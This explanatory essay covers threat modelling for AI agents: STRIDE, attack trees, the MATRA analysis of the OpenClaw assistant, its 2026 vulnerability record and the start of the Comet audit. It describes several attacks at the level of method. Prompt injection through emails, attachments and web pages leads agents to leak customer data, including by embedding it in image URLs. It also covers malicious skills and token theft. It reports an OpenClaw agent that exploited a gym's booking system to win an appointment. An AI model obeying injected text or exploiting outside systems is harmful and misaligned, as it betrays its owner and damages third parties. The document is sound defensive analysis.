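# Threat modelling for AI systems: listing vulnerabilities before anyone attacks

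## How a list of vulnerabilities is made without an attack

Threat modelling is the study of a system's design, without attacking it, to list what could go wrong, who or what could cause the failure, and what to do about it. Software companies have used it since the late 1990s on operating systems, databases and websites, and the same methods now apply to products built on language models. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by fifteen practitioners, defines the activity as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". The analyst works from a drawing or a written description, often before the system is finished, and infers the listed vulnerabilities from that material.

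### The vocabulary

*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), an article for Microsoft's product teams, defines three terms that are still useful. A threat is any potential occurrence, malicious or not, that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. A vulnerability is the "unfortunate characteristic" that makes the threat possible. An attack is an intruder's action that exploits the vulnerability to bring the threat about. Suppose a company keeps its salary records on a file server. The threat is that a stranger reads them, the vulnerability is that the server never checks who is requesting a file, and the attack is the stranger's request.

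An exploit is an attack that works. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, defines it as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, and adds that sometimes the effect is only to demonstrate that the vulnerability exists. An exploit against a language model may be a paragraph of ordinary prose, so "software" is too narrow, but such an exploit can also serve only as a demonstration.

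Standard definitions of a vulnerability don't require anyone to have demonstrated it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for *vulnerability* collects definitions from many government documents, and most describe a weakness that "could be exploited". That wording covers both a weakness that attackers regularly exploit and a missing check that an analyst has just spotted on a diagram. The missing check is a potential vulnerability, meaning that the design suggests it but nobody has yet shown that an attacker can use it.

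NIST's *red team* entry defines the term as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attacks on an organisation, so as to improve its security by demonstrating the impacts of successful attacks and what works for the defenders. Red teaming differs from crime because it is authorised, and from threat modelling because it involves carrying out attacks.

None of these words has a settled use. NIST's entry for *threat* has about twenty definitions, one of which treats a threat as a likelihood or frequency instead of an event. Machine-learning researchers usually use "threat model" to mean the assumptions made about what an attacker can see, what they can change and how many queries they get. For example, NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes attempts to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, and mentions a "label-only threat model" in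 which the adversary sees only the model's final answers. A research paper can state its threat model in this sense in one sentence and contain no threat modelling. The assumptions still matter to an analyst because they are one of the inputs to a list of vulnerabilities.

### Four questions

Most current methods fit the four-question framework that Adam Shostack, who used to help Microsoft's product teams with threat modelling, shaped between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains why he worded each question as he did.

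To answer "What are we working on?", the team makes a drawing, which can be a whiteboard sketch at first. Shostack avoids "What are we building?" because it would make every session cover the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change.

A team makes the list by asking, "What can go wrong?" The wording is plain so that people without security training can answer and nobody spends the meeting arguing about what counts as a threat. Checklists and attack trees help people answer the question.

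To answer "What are we going to do about it?", a team can reduce a risk, remove it by dropping the feature, pass it to somebody else, or accept it and write down why.

The fourth question, "Did we do a good job?", is the hardest to answer. It began as a mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram and had found some threats, and grew to include whether the team fixed the problems and whether its members would do the exercise again. The Threat Modeling Manifesto asks only for a "good enough" job, which is an easier standard for beginners. Neither version includes a way to measure success, and Hernan, Lambert and colleagues admitted in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article, that there are no well-established ways to measure the quality of a threat model. Shostack suggests watching, among other things, whether penetration tests, bug bounties and incident reports turn up fewer or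 milder problems over time, so a good part of the evidence comes from people who attack the system.

### Two methods from 1999

Kohnfelder and Garg's article appeared in an internal Microsoft journal on 1 April 1999 and, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, was not public for more than a decade. It introduced STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of its six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Each threat undermines a property people want from a secure system. For example, spoofing defeats authentication and tampering defeats integrity.

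*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), published that December in a programmers' magazine, describes the other method, which starts from the harm and works backwards. The analyst puts the attacker's goal at the top of a tree and the ways of reaching it below. Each of these becomes a smaller goal with its own branches. To open a safe, for example, a thief can pick the lock, cut through the metal, learn the combination, or arrange for a faulty installation. These branches are joined by OR because any one of them is enough. Overhearing the combination requires both listening in on the owner and getting the owner to say the numbers aloud, so those branches are joined by AND. Analysts can then attach costs or other values to the lowest branches and compare whole attacks.

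An attack tree is useful because it draws attention to easier attacks that people may have overlooked. People used to worry about the length of the keys in PGP, an email encryption program. Schneier's tree of ways to read a PGP message includes much easier methods than breaking the key, such as recording the victim's keystrokes, and longer keys don't prevent those.

STRIDE starts instead from the parts of the system, and it needed a diagram to become a procedure. The 1999 article is a set of categories with examples. Microsoft then spent some years asking its staff to brainstorm threats from a diagram and found that this works "a lot better with some structure" (Shostack, 2007, *STRIDE chart*). The structure was a table linking kinds of threat to kinds of part.

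### The diagram and the table

A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element. A process is a running program, drawn as a circle. A data store is a file or database. A data flow is the movement of information, drawn as an arrow. An outside party, which Hernan and colleagues call an interactor, is a person or system beyond the designers' control that sends or receives data. For threat modelling, analysts add a dotted line, the trust boundary, wherever data passes between parts they trust to different degrees. Hernan and colleagues call the boundary perhaps the most subjective element, since trust depends on the task. For example, most people trust a dentist with their teeth but not with their car.

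A few rules help find mistakes in a diagram. Every data store needs somebody who writes to it and somebody who reads from it, and there must be a process between a person and a disk. In Hernan and colleagues' worked example, a company collects sales figures from its sales force, and the first diagram had a database that nobody read. The customer had never mentioned the readers. They matter for security, even if a designer might call them out of scope, because somebody who can read the database can leak it.

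With the drawing done, the table gives the checks.

| Kind of threat | Meaning | Outside party | Data flow | Data store | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Repudiation | Denying an action afterwards | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people with no right to it | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
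| Denial of service | Making something unavailable to its users | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers without authorisation | | | | ✓ |
| Checks per element | | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The blanks make rough sense. An arrow has no identity to fake and no privileges to steal. The designers never trusted the internals of an outside party, which may well be corrupt, so they only need to ask whether it is who it appears to be and whether it can later deny what it did. A process acts on other people's behalf, so every category applies.

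Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, break the procedure into steps. The analyst draws the diagram and writes down the security assumptions, matches each element to its categories, works through the concrete threats in each category, and documents the ones that apply. For the third step, Microsoft published a catalogue of twelve trees of typical threats. In the sales example, Hernan and colleagues had already discussed tampering with the incoming figures at some length, but a question in the catalogue about time stamps and counters revealed an attack they had missed, in which a salesperson submits the same genuine figures twice and perhaps wins a holiday. Replaying a valid message is an old trick, but it is easy to forget. When Scandariato and colleagues tested the technique on students, the students missed many threats.

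### An email assistant in 31 checks

An assistant that reads its owner's mail, answers questions about it, and writes and sends replies is a small AI agent. NIST describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on the output (for example, by calling a function), and feeds the result back into the next prompt. This assistant's functions are searching the mailbox and sending mail.

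The diagram has two outside parties, the owner and a correspondent who could be anyone with the address. It has one process, the assistant, and one data store, the mailbox. Six flows connect them: orders from the owner to the assistant and answers back, mail from the correspondent to the assistant and replies out, and one flow in each direction between the assistant and the mailbox. A trust boundary separates the correspondent from everything else. By the table, the number of checks is 2×2 for the outside parties, 6 for the process, 3 for the store and 6×3 for the flows:

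2×2 + 6 + 3 + 6×3 = 31

Many of the 31 are ordinary email problems, such as somebody posing as the owner's bank or filling the mailbox with a flood of messages. Others change when a model writes the messages. An owner who repudiates a message by saying "I never sent that" may now be telling the truth, and unless the assistant records the instruction behind each message, no one can determine whether the owner asked for it or the assistant acted on its own.

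The count of 31 checks depends more on how the analyst draws the system than on how much danger it faces. If the analyst draws the language model and the program around it as two processes, with a flow each way between them, the same product gets 43 checks. Hernan and colleagues advise merging similar elements inside one trust boundary, which keeps the work manageable. For this assistant, though, merging hides the place where the program combines the owner's order and the stranger's mail into one text for the model.

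### Following one check through

To check for elevation of privilege at the assistant, the analyst asks whether anyone can get it to do something that only the owner may order. The owner may give the assistant orders, while the correspondent may only send it mail to read. The diagram shows both the orders and the mail as arrows into the same circle, the assistant, so the analyst has to find out what keeps them separate inside it.

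In a conventional mail program, the code keeps commands separate from the text of messages, so nothing written in an email can trigger the "forward" command. A language model receives its instructions and the text it has to read through the same channel. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses in applications built on language models to this. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only ever predicts the next token, or fragment of text, and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. An analyst could mark a boundary between the instructions and the email within the prompt, but nothing in the model would enforce it.

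A stranger can write a message containing instructions, and the assistant may carry them out as if the owner had given them, so this goes on the list of vulnerabilities. It is called prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the instructions are in material the model reads on someone's behalf. NIST's examples include a model in an email client that forwards chosen messages to an attacker's inbox, and one that sends copies of the malicious message to all the user's contacts, so that it spreads like a worm. These attacks often harm the user the assistant is supposed to serve.

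NIST likens the flaw behind prompt injection to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. Developers can fix SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never reads a user's text as a command, and a developer who thinks prompt injection is the same kind of bug will wait for a similar fix. David C doubts that one is coming. NIST does not promise one either, since it says that current mitigations do not offer full protection. The disagreement is mostly about what the comparison leads people to expect, and on that point David C has the stronger argument.

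He advises limiting the damage with ordinary code that does not depend on the model's judgement. He passes on the rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's mail could then summarise it but not forward anything, because a stranger has no right to forward the owner's mail. This restriction also removes much of what makes such an assistant attractive. He suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

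The same weakness shows up under other checks. It looks like spoofing, since the assistant takes the stranger's words for the owner's. It also appears when checking the mailbox, where a hostile message can sit for weeks until the assistant searches old mail. Hernan and colleagues welcome such overlaps and advise against worrying about which label is right. This seems correct, because a second chance to notice a threat matters more than a tidy list.

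A checklist such as STRIDE makes it harder to skip a question, but the answer depends on what the analyst knows about the component. Here, the analyst asked about elevation of privilege at the process because the table has a cell for it. An analyst with the same table in 2006, 16 years before the term "prompt injection" appeared, would reasonably have assumed that a program can tell a command from a letter, and moved on to the next cell.

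### What an entry claims

Written out in full, an entry is a conditional statement, such as "If a stranger can put text in front of the model, the model may treat that text as an order, the assistant can send mail without the owner's approval, and nothing inspects outgoing mail, then a stranger can obtain the owner's private mail." The analyst infers this from the structure of the system, and the conclusion is only as reliable as the premises.

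The premises come from different sources. The diagram shows that strangers' mail reaches the model, and research on other systems shows that models sometimes obey such text. The premise that nothing inspects the outgoing mail may rest only on the diagram not showing a check, and the diagram may have left out a confirmation step that exists in the product. If so, the entry is wrong even though the reasoning is valid.

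Wrongly leaving a threat off the list is worse than wrongly including one, because nobody reading the list can see the omission. If the team assumes that a filter removes hostile text before it reaches the model, the analyst drops the entry, and the weakness remains if the filter misses some. Assumptions therefore determine which threats apply, which is why Scandariato and colleagues have analysts write them down at the start. Schneier similarly uses attack trees to identify the assumptions a system's security depends on. He notes that the security of PGP might depend on nobody bribing its programmers.

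A design diagram also doesn't show mistakes made in the implementation. If a programmer forgets a check that the design calls for, the code has a vulnerability but the diagram stays the same. Kohnfelder and Garg had teams identify threats from the design first, then look for vulnerabilities in the implementation.

Suppose a red team sends the assistant a message and the assistant forwards a bank statement to them. This exploit shows that the premises of the conditional all held together, at least on that day and in that set-up, and it settles whether the model "may" obey. It proves that one failure occurs, but doesn't show how many others there are. CERT/CC separates a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it because a flaw may need a particular configuration. An owner who has switched off automatic sending, for example, may be safe from this exploit.

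Suppose the red team sends a thousand hostile messages and the assistant ignores every one. The entry should still stay on the list, because the failures are evidence that the attack is hard but don't show that it is impossible. There are endless ways to reword an injected instruction, as David C points out when he warns against filters that look for known phrases, so a thousand messages is a small sample. NIST cautions that evaluations may underestimate the vulnerabilities open to people with more time, resources or luck, and that a new attack or a change to the model can overturn an earlier result.

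A finished list does not prove that nothing is missing. Schneier recommends passing an attack tree around for months, and still expects that somebody has forgotten an attack. Hernan and colleagues argue that even a team that deals with every threat to every component cannot show that the whole system is secure, because parts that are safe separately may fail when joined. Often, joining them breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. For example, a mailbox that accepts messages from anyone is fairly harmless, and so is a program that does what its owner writes. The email assistant connects the two, so the program may treat a stranger's message as its owner's instructions.

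Unlike a run of failed attacks, reasoning from the design can rule out attacks nobody has thought of. If the assistant has no function for sending email, no wording of a stranger's message will make it send an email. Such conclusions still depend on a complete diagram of the system. NIST mentions that attackers may be able to extract data through the way a chatbot displays images, because a request for an image on an attacker's server can carry information. An analyst who ruled out email but left this route off the diagram would wrongly conclude that the assistant could not leak data.

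## A personal assistant with tools: the OpenClaw threat model

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers as a personal assistant. It can handle mail, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), edit files, browse the web, post in chat apps and remember earlier conversations. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces it to a November 2025 release called Clawdbot, which changed its name twice in January 2026 and collected over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks. Many people then searched it for vulnerabilities, so we can compare a threat model with an unusually full public record of what they found.

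*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, May 2026) presents a threat model of OpenClaw, a personal assistant with tools. Its method, Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment, adapts a general NIST guide for use on AI agents and has four stages. The analyst first draws a diagram of the system and lists what is worth protecting, then asks the owner to rate the harm of losing each item, then works back from the serious harms to the ways of causing them, and finally scores the result.

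### The diagram and the seven assets

The case study is imaginary, but its set-up uses OpenClaw's documented features and, according to the paper, its default settings. The assistant's owner is a solo developer who sells an online booking system to small businesses. He sends the assistant instructions over Telegram, such as to check the latest sign-ups or put a fix on the test server. An email plugin lets it answer customers' support requests. The website, the payment program and the sales reports depend on one live database of customers, bookings and invoices, which the assistant queries through the shell. A file in the assistant's workspace contains the database password and the keys to other companies' services.

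Everything in the data-flow diagram passes through one process, the gateway, which connects Telegram, email, the language model's provider and the tools. OpenClaw can run some tools in a sandbox, a sealed container with no network connection, but the sandbox is off in this set-up. Even if it were on, only the shell and the file tools would run inside it, while the browser and the messaging tool would run outside.

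Van hamme and colleagues identify seven assets from the diagram: the credentials, the messaging accounts, the workspace files, the conversation history and memory, the assistant application, the database, and the booking system's end users. The end users are included because a hijacked assistant could write to them from an address they trust and ask for their passwords.

### Rating the losses

Next the analyst picks threat sources from NIST's guide, whose list runs from foreign states to user error, and keeps those with a believable motive and a way to reach the assistant. A malicious customer has little technical skill but can legitimately email the assistant. A competitor has moderate skill and wants the customer list or the source code. An opportunistic outsider plants instructions on web pages that the assistant might read. Accidents need no motive, but the analyst includes them because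 the assistant runs commands without asking anyone to confirm them.

For each asset, the owner then rates the harm to the business if one of these sources compromised the asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A low rating means the business would recover quickly, while a high one means major disruption or loss and a long or possibly incomplete recovery. The ratings go into a grid, and the analyst draws nine impact scenarios from it.

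| What happens | Asset | Property lost | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys to other services leak | Credentials | Confidentiality | High |
| Customers or contacts receive unauthorised messages | Messaging accounts | Integrity | High |
| Source code or secrets leak | Workspace files | Confidentiality | High |
| False content enters the long-term memory | Memory | Integrity | Moderate |
| Heavy queries stop bookings and payments | Database | Availability | High |
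| Customers' personal data and bookings leak | Database | Confidentiality | High |
| A changed setting weakens the security controls | Assistant application | Integrity | High |
| Booking or invoice records become wrong | Database | Integrity | High |
| The assistant's messages trick customers into giving up passwords | End users | Confidentiality, integrity | High |

Eight of the nine scenarios are rated high impact, so their ranking depends almost entirely on likelihood. None of the scenarios covers deliberate tampering with the workspace files, although the grid rates this threat as high and the files include the product's source code and deployment scripts. The grid also treats the confidentiality of the assistant's memory as not applicable, which is hard to understand given that the assistant reads customers' mail.

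### Working back to the routes

Each scenario becomes the top of an attack tree, with two objectives below it that the attacker must both achieve. The first is to manipulate the model. The second is then to get the data out if the attacker wants to steal it, to take an unauthorised action if they want to corrupt records, or to use up the database's capacity if they want to stop the service. Accidents get the same kind of tree, with an unexpected error by the model in place of the manipulation.

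Under each objective, the analyst lists techniques, such as indirect prompt injection. Under each technique, they list the specific routes by which it could happen in this installation, such as an injection in a support email. They omit routes that make no sense for a scenario from its tree.

Van hamme and colleagues take their candidate techniques from public catalogues. Three are from OWASP, a community-run foundation for software security: the 2025 edition of its Top 10 for applications built on language models, a February 2025 guide to threats against agents, and the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, published in December 2025. They also use ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US research organisation, and lists from NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and Cisco.

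These catalogues change fast. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 66 techniques in ATLAS in October 2025 and 84 a month later, and dates version 5.4.0 to February 2026. Cunningham (2026), of MITRE, lists another expansion in May, with new techniques and case studies. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) reports that since September 2025 each technique has also carried a maturity label, which grades the evidence for it. The lowest label, "feasible", means that somebody has made the technique work in a research setting.

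A maturity label is evidence that a technique worked somewhere. The catalogue entry for indirect prompt injection is the same for a bank as for this developer, and it doesn't cover whether strangers' mail reaches the model, which tools sit outside the sandbox, or how much damage a leak would do in either case. Those facts come from the diagram and the owner. A catalogue also can't include attacks that nobody has recorded. MITRE (2026) had to add seven techniques when it investigated OpenClaw in February.

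### The scoring rule

The analyst judges two things about each route. The first is capability fit, which compares the attacker's skill with the skill the route demands. A low-capability attacker has a high fit with a route that needs little skill, a moderate fit with one that needs moderate skill, and a low fit with a difficult one. The second is how likely the route is to succeed against the controls already in place. The analyst then uses a table to combine the two into the likelihood of the route.

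| Capability fit | Success against controls: low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

An attacker will choose the easiest route, so each objective gets the likelihood of its likeliest route. The attacker needs every objective, so the scenario gets the lowest of those figures. With low, moderate and high as 1, 2 and 3, the risk is that figure times the impact:

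risk = (lowest, across objectives, of the likeliest route to each) × impact

The possible scores run from 1 to 9. This is the OR and AND logic of Schneier's trees with ratings attached.

### Stealing the customer data

The customer sends a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment. When the assistant reads the attachment, the instructions tell it to look up other customers' records and send them out. It could send them by email or with a shell command that contacts an outside server. It could also use the image route that NIST mentions, putting the data in the web address of an image in its Telegram reply to the developer. The Telegram app fetches such images automatically, whereas an ordinary link would work only if the developer clicked it.

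By default, nothing stops the manipulation or the sending, so both objectives are high, and so is the impact:

3 × 3 = 9

Turning on the sandbox, the obvious remedy, leaves the score at 9 because the most likely route is as likely as before. Inside the sandbox, the shell command has no network access and fails, but the message tool runs outside the container, so the email and the Telegram image still work.

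Van hamme and colleagues get the score down with two other controls: a list of approved email recipients, and a filter that strips suspicious web addresses from the assistant's replies. With both in place they rate every way of sending data out as low. The manipulation stays high, because reading customers' mail is the assistant's job, but the lowest objective now counts as 1:

1 × 3 = 3

The developer's assistant is about as likely to be fooled as before, but it can do less with the stolen data. The paper concludes that limiting what an agent can do is more useful than trying to detect injections, which is also David C's advice.

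The final risk score of 3, however, depends on a questionable skill rating. In the combination table, an effective control reduces a route's likelihood to low only if the capability fit is moderate or lower, so the score assumes that getting the data out takes at least moderate skill for this customer. Yet the paper also describes the attack as needing no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message with embedded instructions. An analyst who rated the required skill as low would get a high capability fit, a moderate likelihood after the same two controls, and a risk score of 6.

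According to the paper's appendix, the browser also runs outside the sandbox, like the message tool, and its routes for sending data remain. Restricting email recipients and cleaning Telegram replies would not stop the assistant from opening a web address that contains customer data. If that route works, the score is still 9, because one open route is enough under this rule.

### A wrong command with no attacker

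The developer asks the assistant to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The assistant writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition about payment, and cancels every booking older than 90 days. Customers who have paid get cancellation notices, the payment program starts issuing refunds, and the sales reports are wrong.

For this to happen the model has to make the mistake and the command has to take effect. The authors rate the mistake as moderately likely. They rate the second part as high, because the assistant can write whatever it likes to the database. The lower figure is 2:

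2 × 3 = 6

If the assistant has an account that can only read the database, the wrong command fails. The second objective falls to low and the risk to 3, although the model makes as many mistakes as before. The assistant is less convenient, however, because it can no longer cancel bookings. Another suggested safeguard, requiring a person to confirm any change before it becomes permanent, would keep that feature.

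The risk score of 6 depends on two choices. The first is to give a scenario the highest rating from any source. The paper's grid rates accidental damage to the records as moderate and deliberate corruption as high, so the accident is also rated high. With its own rating it would score 4, or 2 with read-only access. The second choice is to cap the likelihood of an accident at the chance of the error itself. Without the cap, the combination table would turn a moderate chance of error with nothing to stop it into a high likelihood, and the risk would be 9. The cap is sensible, because the assistant can't run a wrong command more often than it writes one, but it appears in the caption to a tree, while the main text refers the analyst to the table.

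A competitor could also plant an instruction that makes the assistant run an enormous query on the same database and bring the booking system down. This scenario scores 9. Read-only access doesn't prevent this, because the query only reads data. Setting time limits on queries, estimating the resources they need before they run, and capping connections lower the score to 3. The sandbox doesn't help in either case, because the assistant needs access to the database to do its job.

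### Where the scores are weak

Van hamme and colleagues are open about most of this. They base their likelihoods on expert judgement, keep the scales coarse, and show the rating at every point of the tree so that readers can dispute individual ratings. They suggest calibrating the ratings with results from red teaming.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested QClaw, a variant of OpenClaw, with 205 attacks, of which 113 (55.1%) succeeded. Attempts to obtain credentials succeeded 85.7% of the time, and attempts to get data out succeeded 80% of the time. These results support a high rating for sending data out of an unprotected assistant. They don't settle the rating for the malicious customer, because QClaw is a different product and the overall success rate depends on which attacks the testers chose.

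The scoring rule can also understate a risk when there are several routes to the same objective. Take three independent routes, each with a 40% chance of success. An attacker who tries them all succeeds with probability

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

but the rule counts only the likeliest route, 40%. The authors acknowledge the problem and recommend also looking at all the open routes together, though they have no formula for doing so. The rule can err in the other direction too. If two objectives are independent and each has a 50% chance, both succeed a quarter of the time, and taking the lower figure gives a half.

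They write that completeness depends on what the analyst knows and which catalogues the analyst consults. A tree is at least easy to update, since a new technique belongs under a particular objective and affects the scenarios above it. They have tried the method on only one agent, and it doesn't cover threats to privacy as such, which they leave to other methods.

### Starting from assets or from components

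The OpenClaw maintainers' own *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* starts instead with the parts of the software and five trust boundaries between them: who may contact the assistant, how conversations stay separate, where tools run, what happens to content from outside, and where add-ons come from. It then goes through the attacker's stages in ATLAS, from reconnaissance to impact, and lists 22 threats.

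The threat model includes neither the assistant's owner nor a customer database, because the maintainers can't know what any particular user has connected. They can list threats that all users share. One they give top priority is the malicious skill. A skill is a downloadable add-on made up mostly of written instructions, which OpenClaw loads into the model's context as if the owner had written them. People share skills on a marketplace called ClawHub.

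The maintainers' scoring is looser than MATRA's. Two threats with medium likelihood and critical impact get different risk levels, one critical and the other high, and no rule explains the difference. The maintainers also describe the sandbox as the default, while Van hamme and colleagues describe it as off. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, describes a new sandbox in the August release as disabled by default. Readers of a threat model should check premises like this one before the scores, although the risk of customer data theft is 9 whether the sandbox is on or off.

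*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), by three Intel researchers, makes the general case for starting from assets. It argues against taking attacks from a catalogue such as ATLAS and checking whether each would work on the product, because the team has to re-examine the product for every new attack and needs to see inside parts that other companies run. Instead, the team would examine the product's vulnerabilities once, record what each would let an attacker do to the AI assets, and reuse that record whenever a new attack appears. The paper lists eight types of asset, including the model's inputs, training data and parameters, whereas MATRA's assets are things whose loss would hurt the business. Both approaches save work, but only MATRA's shows the developer which problem to fix first.

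An analyst who starts from the business's assets concentrates on the routes that come to mind when thinking about the loss, and may miss others. Checking component by component is more tedious, but it would probably have turned up a flaw like the following, because STRIDE has the analyst consider whether someone could impersonate each outside party. OpenClaw lets the owner list the people who may give it orders. Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 security advisories, across a range of chat services, in which OpenClaw compared that list with a name that users can change. On Telegram, if a trusted contact gave up a username, whoever claimed it next could command the assistant. The programmers regarded matching by username as a feature, so OpenClaw's automated tests confirmed that it worked.

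### What people found in OpenClaw during 2026

Most of the well-known problems became public before MATRA appeared in May, and several before 16 March, the last access date MATRA gives for many of its online sources.

| Problem | Public | Place in MATRA |
|---|---|---|
| Control panels open to the internet | January | Lists the loss of credentials, not this way in |
| Malicious skills | January onwards | No threat source for the skill's author |
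| Takeover through a single click on a link | February | Lists the changed settings, not this way in |
| Web page that plants lasting instructions | February | Lists it |
| Orders accepted from people with the right name | By April | Lists hostile messages, not the faulty name check |
| Flaws in passing on and withdrawing permissions | September | Absent |
| Agent exploits another company's system | September | Absent |

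MITRE describes the four earliest cases. On 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the open internet and could read the credentials stored behind them. A day later, other researchers demonstrated a poisoned skill, which reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. The third case, on 1 February, was an attack that gave the attacker control of the whole computer after one click on a link. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) explains that this attack worked because versions before 2026.1.29 took the address of a gateway from a link and connected to it without asking the user, which let an attacker obtain the access token. On 3 February, the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could make the assistant run a script that adds instructions to its future prompts.

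MATRA covers the HiddenLayer attack well, since its attack trees include injection through web pages and tampering with the assistant's memory and settings. Trellix, another security company, reports that attackers use emails and documents to hijack OpenClaw, which is the same route the malicious customer uses.

The open control panels and the one-click takeover reveal a gap in the trees. Every scenario with an attacker starts with manipulating the model, so there is no branch for somebody who holds the gateway's token and doesn't need to. The gap is partly excusable, because the developer in the paper runs OpenClaw on his own workstation, and a patch for the one-click flaw was available before the paper was written. But Conscia, a security firm, notes that the one-click attack worked even on installations that accept connections only from their own computer. More gateway flaws also kept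 appearing. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April by the part of OpenClaw they concern. The gateway had the most, with 121, and the connections to chat services had 119. Only 11, or 2.3%, concerned the text that the model reads.

The advisories leave out much of what MATRA is about, because OpenClaw's maintainers treat a report of prompt injection as out of scope unless it also bypasses some other boundary. The advisories are therefore poor evidence that prompt injection is a minor threat. Under that rule, the maintainers might well reject a report of the malicious customer's attack, the one that scores 9. The number of reports is also a poor guide to the threat, because most are closed as invalid. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw's founder counts 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, of which the project published 535 and closed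 746 as invalid. It closed 95 of the 109 marked critical. He has an obvious interest in the matter, but his examples of bad reports are fair, such as the complaint that an agent built to run commands can run commands.

Later evidence also points to ordinary software weaknesses. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) collected 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security and found 521 instances of 59 known types of weakness, with access control failures prominent among them. The study counted reported weaknesses and did not check whether anyone could exploit them. But *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports that about 500,000 installations were reachable from the internet and that more than 15,000 of those were directly open to known attacks.

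The case study's least excusable omission is malicious skills. Conscia describes a campaign with 341 of them, about 12% of the marketplace at the time. Suwansathit and colleagues analysed one that posed as a stock-price tool. It used the assistant to tell the user to install a supposedly necessary helper program, which was malware. The user ran it by hand, so no restriction on the assistant's own commands could have stopped it. These attacks were under way by February, and the NIST list of threat sources that MATRA uses includes suppliers. The case study doesn't select a supplier, although the developer it describes handles customer mail with a plugin that volunteers wrote. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a new batch in June, including two that stole data from Macs.

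In September, the security company Trail of Bits completed an audit of the code. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them of high severity and none critical. Some arose because permissions were lost between the steps of a task, and others because access continued after the owner had withdrawn it. Under 26 September, stack.watch also lists a flaw in ClawHub itself that let a person who had published a skill for an organisation take control of the skill after losing their rights there. MATRA's list includes none of these flaws, as one would expect, because it was made from a design diagram.

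A better diagram would not have helped in the gym case. ClawBeat's *Security leaders must prepare for likely threats, not sensationalized agentic attacks* (2026) summarises an article about an OpenClaw agent whose user wanted a booking at a gym. The agent found a security flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to manipulate the appointment queue. MATRA covers accidents, but it relies on the owner to identify what they stand to lose, and the gym's queue is not the owner's asset.

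## An AI browser: the threat model that guided the attacks on Comet

Comet is a web browser made by Perplexity, which is best known for its AI search engine. An assistant in the sidebar can read the open page, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. In April 2025, before the launch, Perplexity hired Trail of Bits, which later audited OpenClaw, to test these features. The same testers drew up Comet's threat model and then attacked the browser along the paths it showed, whereas with OpenClaw one group wrote the threat model and other people found most of the flaws. Having the same testers do both makes it easier to tell what the threat model and the attacks each contributed.

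### From components to paths

Trail of Bits calls its process TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle). Analysts list the system's components and draw a trust boundary wherever a security control, such as a login, separates two of them or should separate them (Trail of Bits, 2025). Components that share boundaries form a trust zone. According to *Continuous TRAIL* (2025), Trail of Bits' guide to keeping the model up to date, a new component belongs in an existing zone if an attacker who got into another part of that zone would automatically get the new component too.

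Next, the analysts pair each connection with the people who might abuse it, focusing on connections that cross a boundary. They call each pair a threat actor path. From these paths they write threat scenarios, each describing one way an attacker could exploit a single connection across a boundary. In one scenario from a 2022 review of Linkerd, a program that manages traffic between the parts of a large online service, an attacker with limited internal access reads performance data about the rest of the system. The reviewers investigated further and found a monitoring dashboard with no access controls.

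The analyst asks who could use each connection and what they would gain, rather than checking each part against a list of threats, as with STRIDE. A client can end the work once the scenarios are written, then save money by using them to limit a later code review or test to a few scenarios or components.

### The paths through Comet

Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes two main trust zones. One is the user's machine, which holds the browser profiles, browsing data and cookies, including those that keep the user logged in to websites. The other is Perplexity's servers, which run the chat and agent sessions. The assistant connects the two zones through tools that fetch the content of a web address, control the browser and search the browsing history.

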